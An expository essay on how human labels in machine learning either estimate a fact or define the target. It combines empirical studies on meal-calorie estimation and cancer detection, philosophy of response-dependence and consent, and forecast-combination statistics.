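# Human labels that estimate a fact and human labels that define the target

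## What a human label can be a label of

A *label* is a recorded human judgment about an item that developers use to train or test a machine-learning model. The person who gives it is the *labeler* (also called an annotator or rater), and the *target* is what the model should get right. A radiologist who marks a scan as free of cancer is labeling it, and so is a contract worker who picks the better of two chatbot answers. These labels look alike in a dataset but can relate differently to the target. The patient either has cancer or does not, whatever the radiologist writes, while the worker's choice may partly determine which answer is better. This difference affects how useful human labels are once a model judges the same items more accurately than the labelers do.

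Suppose a restaurant has cooked rice and grilled fish with cashew sauce for a diner. How many calories does the meal have? Does the diner like it? Does she agree to be served it after hearing that it contains nuts? A person can answer each question, and a developer can record each answer as a label.

The calorie question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Isobe, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of AI-Based Nutrient Estimation from Standardized Hospital Meal Images*, photographed 15 hospital meals, weighed the cooked ingredients and calculated the energy from Japan's standard food composition tables. The meals averaged 605 kilocalories. Ten dietitians then estimated the energy from the photographs alone. The mean of their estimates was off by about 22 kilocalories per meal in one direction or the other, and was 15 kilocalories too low on average. Researchers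 call the true value that a label should capture the *ground truth*. The difference between the labels and that value is *label noise*, whether it is random or consistently too high or too low. Individual dietitians can be much noisier than a group mean. In *An Evaluation of ChatGPT for Nutrient Content Estimation from Meal Photographs*, seven dietitians and ChatGPT judged 38 meals, and their agreement ranged from 0.31 to 0.67 depending on the nutrient, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Leaving ChatGPT out made no significant difference to the agreement.

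Even the weighed figure is a kind of estimate, since food tables give typical values for an ingredient, not those of this particular fish. In practice, "ground truth" often means the best available set of answers. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, note that the true value may be unknown or disputed, so researchers often treat "gold labels", usually expert labels for part of the data, as if they were the truth.

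Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the relation between label and truth into a formula borrowed from survey research and psychology:

Y(i, j, t) = μ(j) + ε(i, j, t)

The label Y that labeler i gives to item j on occasion t equals the item's true value μ plus an error ε. Part of the error comes from the item (oil hidden under a sauce), part from the labeler (a dietitian who always guesses low) and part from the moment, such as tiredness. The true value μ depends only on j, so it is the same whoever does the labeling. For tasks such as judging whether a remark is offensive, Chew and colleagues allow a second version, in which the true value is μ(i, j) = μ(j) + δ(i, j), where δ is a stable difference in how labeler i interprets the item. Whether the diner likes the fish fits this second version, because the true answer for her may differ from the true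 answer for another diner.

### The change-the-answer test

The two kinds of label differ in whether the correct answer for the same item would have been different if the labeler had given a different considered answer. If not, the label is *fact-estimating*, meaning that it is evidence about a target that does not depend on the label. If so, the label is *target-defining*, meaning that it wholly or partly determines the correct answer.

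Had the dietitian written 700 kilocalories instead of 600, somebody would have typed a different number into the dataset, and the plate would have held the same food. Had the diner decided, after eating and thinking about it, that she did not care for the fish, then "she likes it" would have been the wrong answer. Had she said no to the nuts, the waiter would have had no permission to serve her. (Philosophers dispute whether an answer like the one about the fish makes anything true or only follows from something that already was; the test does not decide between them.)

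The word "considered" is there because people sometimes misreport their own judgments. The diner may tap the wrong star rating on the restaurant's tablet, or answer while distracted. To count such mistakes, Chew and colleagues used a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, and had written down their reasons. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. When an annotator rejected a label of their own, Chew and colleagues counted it as an error by that person's own standard.

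The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items than on the others when labels were compared with the group's consensus, but about a third lower when they were compared with each annotator's own later verdict. The ninefold difference is partly a result of the method, because Chew and colleagues derived their measure of ambiguity from the pattern of the annotations. Still, many labels that looked like mistakes under one definition of the target were judgments that the annotators stood by.

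A statement about oneself does not always define the target. Chew and colleagues give the example of a survey that asks the same person twice how many hours of television they watched per day last week. The true figure is 3, and the person answers 2 one time and 4 the next. The true figure doesn't depend on the person's answer, so each answer is an estimate, and a log kept by the television would be more accurate. The answer to "Did you enjoy what you watched?", however, can define the target.

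Practitioners more often sort labels by whether the question is objective or subjective. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide for people who study records of AI behavior, recommends direct measurement or one careful grader for objective features, and several graders for subjective ones such as harmfulness or tone. This is sensible advice for deciding how to collect labels, but it does not show which labels a better predictor could replace. "Will most customers enjoy this?" and "did you enjoy this?" sound equally subjective, but only the second gives the person answering special authority on the answer.

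Disagreement among labelers also doesn't show whether their labels estimate a fact or define the target. The seven dietitians disagreed a lot about the energy content of meals, though each meal had one true value. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) describe the long-standing habit of treating annotators as noisy instruments that approximate a single truth. They argue that sometimes no such truth exists, because reasonable people who fully understand the question still answer it differently. They also collect cases of disagreement on questions that look factual, such as whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". Agreement doesn't prove that labels are correct either, because annotators can all misread the instructions in the same way, as Harvey and colleagues point out.

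### Self-reports, group responses and authorizing acts

A person's label can define a target in at least three ways. The simplest is the *self-report*, a statement about one's own state, such as comfort, pain or pleasure. The diner's considered answer about whether she liked the fish doesn't need anyone else's confirmation. If forty other customers loved it, we have reason to expect that she will too, but we shouldn't overrule her if she says she didn't.

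Some properties depend on the responses of a group. A joke is funny to an audience, and a word is offensive to a community, because enough of its members take it that way. A single changed answer barely affects the target, so one has to apply the test to the group. The word would not have been offensive to the community if most members had given a different considered answer. Each member's label is both a small part of the target and a sample from which an analyst estimates the rest. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), which analyzes what raters of language models are supposed to contribute, recommends recording the share of people who say yes in such cases, not just the majority verdict, because the spread of opinion is the fact in question.

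A sample can be unrepresentative even when every answer in it is sincere. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which American workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were disproportionately white and young. Perhaps no one can correct these workers about what offends them, but the average of their answers may still be a poor estimate of what offends Americans as a whole.

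An *authorizing act* is a consent, a vote or an instruction that changes what others may or must do. The diner's yes to the cashew sauce isn't evidence about the sauce. It permits the waiter to serve her the dish, and only because somebody told her about the nuts first. Coyne argues that evidence gives a developer a reason to believe something because of what a person says, whereas authority gives the developer a reason to act directly because of who the person is. He doubts that being an annotator is enough to give one person this authority. He thinks annotators could acquire it as members of a random or representative group, and probably only if the developer consents to be bound by them. If he is right, few of the ratings that companies now collect are authorizing acts.

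These cases may differ considerably when someone can predict the answer well. A friend who has cooked for the diner for years may know what she will say about the fish before she tastes it, and the friend's guess may be as useful as the diner's own report for planning a dinner. But if the friend is just as confident about what she would say to the nuts, that does not obviously permit anyone to skip asking her.

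### Whose judgment it is

A label's kind depends on its target and on whose judgment determines that target. A restaurant chain might hire a taster to say which of two sauces its customers will like. She uses her own palate, and her report may read exactly like a diner's: "the second one is better, less salty." But she is estimating a fact about the customers, and her answer doesn't change what they like. She can be wrong about all of them, and a model with good sales data might do her job better. When she says whether she likes her own lunch, she is giving a self-report.

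AI developers often hire people to judge on behalf of others. Coyne quotes the researchers behind InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings in 2022, as writing that they were aligning it to their own preferences, with the hired labelers following their instructions. OpenAI used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cutoff when it chose labelers. The researchers' judgment therefore defined the target, and the labelers estimated it. Coyne adds that raters can inform a developer about a community's views either by being good at detecting what others think or by belonging to a representative sample. A developer needs skilled guessers to estimate other people's views, but ordinary members of the community if the raters are to give their own.

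In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski describes an example in which the target changes. Researchers at Google, Stanford and Amazon asked people to tag 58,000 Reddit comments with emotions. One comment read "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five annotators gave five different answers, among them gratitude, admiration, and excitement with joy. The published consensus kept only tags that at least two people had chosen, which left "approval", though three of the five had not picked it. A model trained on the consensus labels predicted them better than 87% of the human annotators did.

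What the model had become good at depends on the target. If the target is what the writer felt, the annotators were outsiders estimating it, and the writer's own considered answer would have been better evidence than all of theirs. If the target is how readers take the comment, each annotator's answer was part of it, and the two-vote rule discarded most of those answers. As Kucharski reads it, the model had at best learned the researchers' rule for combining votes. The result of such a rule can also be a legitimate target, and he mentions LIBOR, the London interest rate benchmark, an average of estimates that banks submitted. A trader who needed to predict the published rate had to predict that average, whether or not the banks' estimates were accurate.

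The same reasoning applies when a machine gives the label. Harvey and colleagues list the annotator's identity as a separate source of faults, because an AI-generated annotation is the wrong thing to collect when a task should elicit human preferences, whatever its content. This holds when the developer wanted people's own answers, but if the developer wanted a forecast of those answers, the AI has the same role as the hired taster and should be judged by how often it is right.

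Often nobody has told the labelers which of these is wanted. Coyne notes that the InstructGPT instructions asked labelers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. He suggests wordings that would separate the tasks. A labeler asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" is estimating what others think, while one asked "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" is taking part in a decision. If some labelers answer the first question and some the second, the dataset has no single target, and collecting more such labels will not fix that.

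### When the model is better than the labeler

This matters more because human labels are no longer the most accurate source on every question. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) reports that classifiers match or exceed specialists on narrow benchmarks in radiology, pathology and dermatology, and notes that the usual scores assume that the experts' labels are correct. Scoring a model against specialists' labels cannot show that it is better than they are, because the model loses a point wherever it is right and they are wrong. Audits of published answer keys do find wrong labels.

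The evidence on calories is mixed. In the hospital-meal study, ChatGPT-4o's estimates differed from the weighed value by 38.5 kilocalories on average, compared with 22.4 for the dietitians' mean. It also overestimated fat by about half, but it was already an old model when the study appeared. *Efficacy of FiberMore, an AI-Based mHealth Intervention to Increase Dietary Fiber Intake*, the protocol for a diabetes trial, includes the developers' claim that their own model estimates energy from photographs better than dietitians do. In *Domain-Dependent Performance of Human Experts and AI Systems in Pediatric Menu Evaluation*, AI systems did worst, with a mean error of 260 kilocalories compared with 148 for nutrition specialists. That comparison is based on 77 very unevenly distributed estimates, and the reference was an expert panel's rating, so some of the measured error may be the panel's.

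Pancreatic cancer is a cleaner case, because radiologists' readings of a scan can be checked against whether the patient later develops the disease. BMJ Group's *Offers potential to shift diagnosis to early stage, treatable disease, say researchers* announced a study in the journal *Gut* in April 2026. The researchers took abdominal CT scans of 219 patients in whom radiologists had seen no sign of disease and who were later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. They mixed these with scans of 1,243 people who had not developed the disease up to three years later. An AI model named REDMOD identified 73% of the future cancer patients, and experienced radiologists identified 39%. For scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the figures were 68% and 23%.

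REDMOD is still not ready for screening. In an independent group, it correctly cleared about 81% of cancer-free scans, but raised a false alarm for nearly one healthy person in five. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* warns that results look better in study groups with many cases than they do at the disease's real rate. If 10 people in 1,000 had the cancer, a test with these figures would flag about 7 of them along with some 190 healthy people. The patients in the study were also not ethnically diverse, and Mayo Clinic, which developed the model, is still running a study that follows patients forward in time.

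The original readings were still labels that estimated a fact. Competent people made them, but later diagnoses corrected them. A test that used those readings as the correct answers would have counted each of the model's early detections as a false alarm.

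## Philosophical arguments: does the judgment track the answer or make it?

If the diner's considered verdict on the fish had been different, the correct answer would have been different too. This may be because her verdict settles whether she likes the fish, or because the way it tasted to her led to both the liking and the verdict. The verdict and the truth change together in either case, so the change-the-answer test cannot distinguish between the two explanations. But if she already liked or disliked the fish before she gave her verdict, someone else might be able to find that out another way.

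In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro defines the pious as what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro agrees that the gods love the acts because they are pious. Socrates points out that the acts are dear to the gods because the gods love them. The gods' love therefore explains why the acts are dear to them, but something else must explain why the acts are pious. The definition fails even if the gods love every pious act and nothing else. The gods are in effect labelers who never make a mistake, and we can't tell from their perfect record whether their labels estimate piety or define it.

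### Wright's four conditions

The philosopher Crispin Wright turned Socrates's question into a test, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* reconstructs from his books and papers. Wright starts from *best opinion*, the judgment that a suitable person forms in suitable conditions. For color, this is someone with normal eyesight who understands the color word and looks attentively at a nearby surface in good light, such as the light outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer day. If x is any object and S is any such observer, then:

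If conditions are optimal, (x is red ↔ S judges that x is red)

The double arrow means "if and only if". People can accept this formula and still disagree about why it holds. Perhaps good eyesight lets S track which things are red. Or perhaps the judgments of people like S determine which things are red, and there is no further fact for them to get right. Wright calls this a dispute about the order of determination.

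Wright's formula puts the optimal conditions first because creating them can change the object. For example, a red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room and turns green when someone switches on the light. If "red" meant "would look red in good light", the chameleon would not have been red in the dark. Wright's formula avoids this mistake because it applies only while the light is on.

Wright holds that judgments determine the answer only if the formula meets four conditions. The *a priority* condition is that anyone who understands the word "red" can see that the formula is true just by thinking about it. If people had to run experiments to find out whether careful observers get colors right, the colors would have to be something separate from the observers' judgments. The *substantiality* condition rules out empty descriptions of the optimal conditions. If "optimal" meant "whatever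 it takes for S to judge correctly", the same kind of formula would also be true of calories. The *independence* condition is that the description must not assume any facts about the object's color, since the judgments are supposed to settle those. The *extremal* condition is that there is no better explanation of why the formula meets the other three conditions than that judgments determine the answer.

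Wright argues that color passes this test and shape fails it. To judge whether something is pear-shaped, a person has to look at it from several positions, and its shape must not change while they do. But this assumes that it already has a shape, which violates the independence condition. Wright thinks several people could avoid this problem by looking from different sides at the same moment. Their judgments would still fail the a priority condition, because shape can also be determined by measurement. A square has four equal sides and four right angles, and people know only from experience that careful looking usually agrees with measuring them. If the two disagree, the measurement is what counts. The dietitians who estimated energy from photographs were in the same position as people who judge a square by eye, because weighing the ingredients could show that their estimates were wrong.

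Pain is a harder case. Someone who understands the word "pain" is in pain if and only if she judges that she is, and this seems to meet every condition except the extremal one. Wright thinks the better explanation is that she is directly aware of pain that is already there, and so doesn't get it wrong, rather than that her judgment creates the pain.

If a patient is directly aware of her pain, her report tracks a fact, even though nobody else can measure it. The report still counts as target-defining under the change-the-answer test, because her considered answer would have been different only if the sensation had been different. This hardly matters while the patient is the best judge of her own pain, but it would matter a lot if somebody found a better way to detect it.

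### Red and funny

Philosophers call concepts like red *response-dependent*. Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989. A concept is response-dependent in his sense if we can know, from understanding it alone, that it applies to a thing if and only if the thing would produce a certain response in people under favorable conditions. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, adds that one must be able to describe the favorable conditions without just calling them the conditions in which people get it right. The response can be a laugh or the way a thing looks, and need not be a considered judgment.

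In his 1987 Oxford lecture *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, Wright tries out a definition of this kind for humor, on which a thing is funny if and only if it tends to amuse people in ordinary circumstances. He leaves open whether "people" means many people, most people or normal people. On any of these versions, a joke can be funny even if nobody laughs at it on a given night. A listener has the final say on whether the joke amused her, but she can be wrong about whether it is funny. Her amusement gives her some reason to call it funny, but other people's reactions can outweigh that reason.

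Whether a judgment makes something red or detects that it is red depends largely on who counts as normal. If normal is statistical, meaning that normal people function as most of us do, then a thing is red, or funny, because of how most of us respond to it. If a normal observer is instead someone in whom nothing interferes with the ability to detect red, then the redness is already there and the response only reflects it. Wright credits Johnston with noticing that the same "if and only if" sentence allows both readings. A comedy festival that picks judges because they resemble its audience is using the statistical reading, while one that picks people who have spotted good comedians before they were famous is treating funniness as something to detect.

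Philosophers also disagree about what a response-dependent word refers to. On the theory that Johnston explored, to be red is to be disposed to look red. We want to say that a tomato looks red because it is red, but Johnston himself saw that this explains very little if being red just means being disposed to look that way. Frank Jackson and Pettit propose that "red" may refer to an ordinary physical property, such as the way a surface reflects different wavelengths of light. On their view, human responses explain how the word came to refer to that property. Speakers wanted to talk about the same feature of things, so they learned to discount how things look in conditions where their impressions differed.

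If Jackson and Pettit are right about color, people's judgments were needed to fix what "red" means, but an instrument that measures reflected light can now do much of the sorting. Human labels of this kind would be essential at the start and much less so afterwards. Funniness is probably different, because nobody knows of a physical feature that all amusing jokes share. The final check on a prediction about a joke is still an audience's reaction.

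Labels of funniness can also go out of date. It seems more natural to say that an old comedy routine has stopped being funny when audiences no longer laugh at it, although one can insist that it is as funny as ever by the standards of 1920. By contrast, Wright and the philosopher Peter Railton both hold that colors need not change even if everyone became color-blind, because "red" is tied to the responses of people as they actually are now. For Simon Blackburn, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, even unanimous agreement does not make moral labels correct. He says that if everyone came to think it permissible to mistreat animals, this would only mean that "everybody has deteriorated".

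### Hume's wine tasters

Sometimes there seems to be no normal response. In *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, Wright (2016) discusses Tim, who finds stewed rhubarb delicious, and Paul, who does not. Many people want to say that neither is making a mistake. Hume starts from a general version of this view in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). On this view, only one of a thousand opinions about a matter of fact is true, but a thousand different sentiments about the same object can all be right, because a sentiment does not refer to anything beyond itself.

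Hume then points out that nobody applies this consistently. Someone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, as Milton's equal would sound like someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. So Hume looks for a standard of taste, a rule that reconciles people's sentiments or at least a decision that confirms one and condemns another.

He takes his main example from *Don Quixote*. Two relatives of Sancho Panza taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other tastes iron. The company laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

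The key proves that the men had detected something real. It doesn't prove that the wine was good, or that a trace of iron makes wine worse. Each verdict combined a fact-estimating label ("there is leather in this") with an evaluation ("it is good"), and a chemist could have replaced only the first. Hume grants that beauty belongs to sentiment, not to the object, but he thinks that certain qualities in objects are naturally suited to produce the sentiment. He says that producing general rules of criticism, drawn from works that have pleased people in many countries and periods, is like finding the key. If a bad critic accepts such a rule for other works, one can show him that it also applies to the work in front of him.

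Hume thinks few people are qualified to judge art. A critic needs a delicate taste, or he will notice only the coarsest qualities of a work. He needs practice, or his verdict will be confused, and he must have compared many works, or he will admire trivial ones. He must also be free of prejudice and have the good sense to see how the parts of a work serve its purpose. Hume calls the joint verdict of such people, wherever they exist, "the true standard of taste and beauty".

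Readers of the essay still disagree about whether this verdict is evidence of merit or constitutes it. Several passages suggest that it is evidence. Hume says that if nobody had emptied the cask, one man's taste would have been just as delicate and the other's just as dull. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleases them in Paris and London, which seems to be a sign of something in the poems. The philosopher Timothy Costelloe goes further and takes the general rules to be Hume's actual standard. On this reading, a predictor that learned which features of works please people could in principle judge better than the critics.

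Hume's statement that the verdict *is* the standard supports the other side, as does his belief that value comes from sentiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he never withdraws that belief in the essay, and even the worst critic says nothing false. But if the verdict constitutes merit, Hume's argument seems circular, because the best works are those that true judges approve of, and true judges are people who approve of the best works. He can avoid the circle by identifying the judges from their five marks, but that leads to a regress, since someone must then decide whether a critic's taste is delicate enough and whether he has made the right comparisons.

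Hume answers that these are questions of fact, which people can investigate like any other. This is convincing for practice and comparison, which one could almost count, but less so for prejudice. Hume thought it as absurd to put John Bunyan on a level with Joseph Addison as to call a pond as big as the ocean, and few critics today would agree with him. He presumably thought he was reporting what unprejudiced readers feel.

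Hume admits that even fully qualified judges will differ because of their temperament or the period they live in. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard could decide between these preferences. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the joint verdict constitutes the standard because it includes such blameless differences, not because the judges converge. If that is right, a single winning answer misrepresents what the judges said. Coyne's advice to record the share of people who say yes would then apply to good critics as well as to ordinary audiences.

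### Promises and consents

A critic's verdict responds to a book that already exists, but people can also create new facts by what they accept or say. A banknote is money because people accept it as money, and two people become married by saying certain words to a registrar. Hindriks (2006) argues in *Acceptance-Dependence* that the accounts of Johnston and Wright don't cover every concept that depends on people's responses, and he proposes a social kind of response-dependence.

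J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), called utterances such as "I promise" and "I bet you sixpence" *performatives*. Someone who says them in the right circumstances is making a promise or a bet, not describing one. Performatives have their own ways of going wrong. If the bride or groom is already married, a wedding ceremony misfires and no marriage takes place. If a person promises something she doesn't intend to do, she abuses the procedure, but she has still promised.

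In a passage that Wright quotes, Austin denied that a promise is an especially confident prediction about oneself: "promising is not something superior, in the same scale as hoping and intending". When a guest who fully intends to come to dinner at eight promises to come, she gives the host her word, but she does not become any surer that she will come.

Suppose a guest says "I'll be there at eight" and arrives at nine. Her statement was wrong if it was a forecast, but if it was a promise, she broke it, and the fault lies in what she did that evening, because her lateness didn't make the promise any less binding. A friend who knows her habits may have told the host to expect her at nine. His forecast was more accurate than her promise, but it didn't oblige her to do anything.

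Consent works similarly, except that it removes an obligation. The diner may later regret saying yes to the cashew sauce, but regret doesn't show that her yes was inaccurate. The validity of her consent depends on whether she knew about the nuts, whether anyone pressured her and whether the decision was hers to make. The friend's prediction that she will say yes can reasonably be judged by its accuracy, but that prediction is separate from her answer.

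Philosophers call the ability to make such changes a *normative power*. Moving house can also change what a person owes, such as local tax, but this is a side effect. Joseph Raz, in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), argues that an act exercises a normative power when it is allowed to change people's duties partly because they should be able to make that change if they want to. David Owens, in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), thinks that people have an interest in this control for its own sake, apart from their interest in avoiding harm. If he is right, a waiter who correctly guesses what the diner would accept, without asking her, may protect her from every harm and still deprive her of that control.

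Heidi Hurd's *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996) treats consent as a state of mind that requires no public act. On this view, a perfect mind reader could discover that the diner had consented before she said so, but he would be detecting a decision she had already made. On Hurd's view, as on those that require a public act, knowing that she *would* consent if asked is not the same as having her consent.

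### The objection from idealized judgment

Both Wright and Hume discount some answers. Hume says that a man with a fever would not insist on his palate as the judge of flavors. This suggests an objection to the idea that a person's answer can ever define a target. If the target is an *idealized judgment*, meaning what the diner would say if she were healthy, attentive and well informed, then her answer today is only a fact-estimating label, and perhaps a noisy one. Her friend might estimate the target better, and so might a model that has learned from many people's reports.

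This is correct for some mistakes. If the diner has a cold and calls the soup bland, her friend may know better than she does whether she likes it. The change-the-answer test already allows for such cases with the word "considered". But the correction is modest. Anyone can say what a cold is without knowing what she thinks of the soup, and she can taste it again next week. Her friend has predicted her later answer, and that answer remains the check on his prediction.

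The more we idealize a reader, the less definite it is what she would prefer. If the ideal includes a fifty-year-old's experience, Hume's twenty-year-old may prefer Tacitus, but Hume sees no reason to rank that preference above her love of Ovid. Her preference might also depend on the order in which she reads the books, since Tacitus could change what she looks for in a poet. If several equally good ways of improving a reader lead to different preferences, there is no single idealized judgment to estimate. This reply doesn't cover every case, because all of these improved readers might still put Milton above Ogilby. A model could predict that shared verdict better than a careless reader's first impression does.

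Someone also has to decide what counts as an improvement. Wright considers the judgment that Jones's remark was culpably insensitive. The ideal judge would know Jones's motives and what he could have foreseen, make no errors of fact or logic, and pay full attention. She would also have to be morally suitable, with the right principles or sentiments. But whether she is suitable is itself a moral question, so this condition assumes moral facts that the judgment was supposed to settle. It also comes close to guaranteeing that the judge is right. It therefore violates both the independence and the substantiality conditions, and Wright concludes that moral qualities are unlike both colors and shapes. A system that claims to predict ideal moral judgment has to get its standard of suitability from someone.

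If that standard is whatever an ideal judge would endorse, then this judge needs a standard too, and the chain ends only where an actual person endorses something. But this doesn't restore authority to every answer a person gives. The diner might tell her friend once, "Ignore what I say about food when I have a cold," and he could apply that rule for the rest of her life. Human endorsement would still be necessary, but a single instruction could replace many ratings.

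The objection is weakest against authorizing acts, because someone who consents or refuses is not guessing what a better version of herself would choose. A diner who foolishly turns down a dish she would have loved has still refused it. Her consent can be invalid if she lacked information, so an ideal of some kind plays a role here too. But the remedy is to inform her and ask again, not to treat the choice an informed diner would probably have made as her own. Isaiah Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), warned that people who claim to speak for someone's "real" self can justify overriding anything that person actually says. A more accurate theory of the real self would make such overriding easier to justify.

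### Mistakes about one's own mind

So far, the diner has been wrong only because of a cold or a lack of information. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people are also bad at reporting their current experience, even when they are calm and think hard about it. Many believe, for example, that they see a wide area in front of them clearly. But if they look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they cannot tell its suit or value until it is almost in front of them.

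In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He considers this sincerely and finds no anger. He says he is wrong, because she reads his face better than he reads his own mind. Severe pain is the usual counterexample, since it is hard to see how anyone could mistake it. But even if Wright is correct that people cannot be wrong about pain, the same may not be true of mild irritation or of how clearly one sees.

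If self-reports can be wrong in this way, a report of anger is evidence about the anger and does not create it. The man's state defines the target. His wife can overrule his report only by being right about him, and what she or most people would feel over the same dishes doesn't settle whether he is angry. But she couldn't easily do without such reports, because she probably learned what his angry face looks like partly from occasions when he knew he was angry and said so. Someone building an instrument to detect anger would have a similar problem, because there is no equivalent of the weighed meal to calibrate it against. The reports are needed as a body of evidence even though each of them can be mistaken. How consistent people's reports are is a question for field studies.

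Speakers have more authority about their own intentions. Wright's formula is that, in optimal conditions, a person intends to do something if and only if she judges that she intends to do it. The optimal conditions have to exclude self-deception. But there is no complete list of the ways people deceive themselves, so this amounts to excluding whatever would make her wrong, which makes the formula empty. Wright therefore presumes that people are not deceiving themselves unless there is evidence that they are. A man who says every morning that he intends to go shopping but never goes eventually provides such evidence. Until then, his judgment partly determines what he intends. On this account, first-person authority is the right to be believed by default, and it doesn't require infallibility.

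A person who answers a question about herself is often making a decision rather than reporting an observation. When a waiter asks a diner what she will have, she may decide on the fish as she answers, without searching her mind for an existing intention, and her answer is the order. Her friend may have known for an hour what she would choose, but the kitchen had no order until she gave it. Similarly, a man may fail to notice that he is angry, and his wife may be the better judge of his mood, but if he says he won't do the dishes, his saying so is a refusal regardless of what she sees in his face.

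## Statistical models: what a label is worth when the model is more accurate

A refusal counts even if someone predicted it, but developers collect most labels for their information. How much information a label adds depends on how accurate the model already is and whether the model makes the same mistakes as the labeler.

### Weighting an expert against a better model

Suppose a dietitian and a model both estimate how many grams of protein a meal contains, and neither is too high or too low on average. Their errors are independent. The standard deviation of the errors, which is roughly the size of a typical error, is 4 grams for the dietitian and 1 gram for the model.

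The best combined estimate is then a weighted average. Bates and Granger worked out the weights in 1969, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), by minimizing the variance of the combined error (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). If σ_m is the model's standard deviation and σ_e the expert's, the expert's weight is:

w = σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_e²)

The model's variance is the numerator, so the expert's figure gets more weight when the model is less accurate. The weight here is 1/(1 + 16), or 1/17. If the dietitian's figure is 8 grams above the model's, the combined estimate should be about half a gram above the model's. The variance of the combined error is 16/17, so the typical error falls only from 1 gram to 0.97. A simple average of the two figures would raise it to about 2.1 grams.

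In practice, analysts have to estimate the weights from past errors. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) addresses the well-known puzzle that supposedly optimal weights often perform poorly on new data. That poor performance is a good reason to prefer simple averages when two forecasters are about equally accurate, but not when one is four times as accurate as the other. The weights can also change with the kind of item. If the model's typical error rises to 8 grams on an unfamiliar cuisine and the dietitian's stays at 4, her weight becomes 64/80, or 80%.

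The dietitian and the model might also both overlook the same ingredient, in which case their errors are correlated. *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of teaching notes, derives the weight for this case. Writing ρ for the correlation, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion, the expert's weight is:

w = (σ_m² − ρσ_mσ_e) / (σ_m² + σ_e² − 2ρσ_mσ_e)

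With errors of 4 and 1, the numerator is 1 − 4ρ, which is zero at a correlation of 0.25. The dietitian then adds nothing, even though most of the variation in her errors is unrelated to the model's errors. In general, the expert's weight reaches zero when ρ equals σ_m/σ_e, so the more accurate the model is relative to the expert, the lower the correlation at which the expert adds nothing.

When the correlation is above 0.25, the dietitian's estimate gets a negative weight. This makes sense if something about the meal pushes both estimates up but pushes hers up further, because her high figure is then a sign that the model's is a little too high as well. At a correlation of 0.5, using the negative weight reduces the typical error to 0.96 grams, but only if the analyst knows the correlation accurately.

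Measured correlations between errors are often high enough to matter. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) compares predictions of how much work software projects will take. In the one dataset that included human estimates, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.31 to 0.34, while the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.92 with each other. By the formula above, a human whose errors have a correlation of 0.33 with the model's should get a positive weight as long as her typical error is less than about three times the model's. A second model whose errors have a correlation of 0.92 with the first model's should get a positive weight only if its typical error is less than about 9% larger than the first model's. A human can therefore be more useful than a second model even if she is much less accurate, because her errors are less correlated with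 the first model's.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that the errors of people and language models are also positively correlated, quite strongly on a set of forecasting questions and more modestly in predictions about survey experiments. Telling the model to correct for human errors, argue against the obvious answer or rely on different information did not reliably change the correlation. Few of these instructions led to a combined forecast that beat the human forecast alone, and the gains were small because the humans were much more accurate than the model. The formula is the same for people and models, so the less accurate source adds little in either case.

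A similar limit applies to yes-or-no judgments. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that a team can outperform its best member only if the correlation between the members' errors is below a threshold. The threshold approaches zero as both members become nearly perfect.

### Why a model can be better than the people who trained it

Developers rarely have just one expert. If sixteen dietitians each have a typical error of 4 grams, and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has a typical error of 4/√16, or 1 gram, which is as accurate as the model. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) makes the same point about classification, where several mediocre labelers can provide at least as much information as one expert.

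Correlation limits this too. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For N equally accurate labelers whose errors all have correlation ρ with each other, the effective number is:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.25, sixteen dietitians are worth about 3.4 independent ones. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ, so no number of dietitians would be worth more than four independent ones. The typical error of their average would never fall below 2 grams, and the model would remain more accurate however many dietitians the developer hired.

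Chew and colleagues distinguish labeling errors that come from the item, the labeler and the moment. The source of an error affects whether averaging removes it. Asking the same dietitian again averages out only her momentary slips. Asking many dietitians also averages out their personal tendencies, if some guess high and others low. But averaging doesn't remove an error that the item causes in all of them, or a bias from a wrong rule that they all learned at college.

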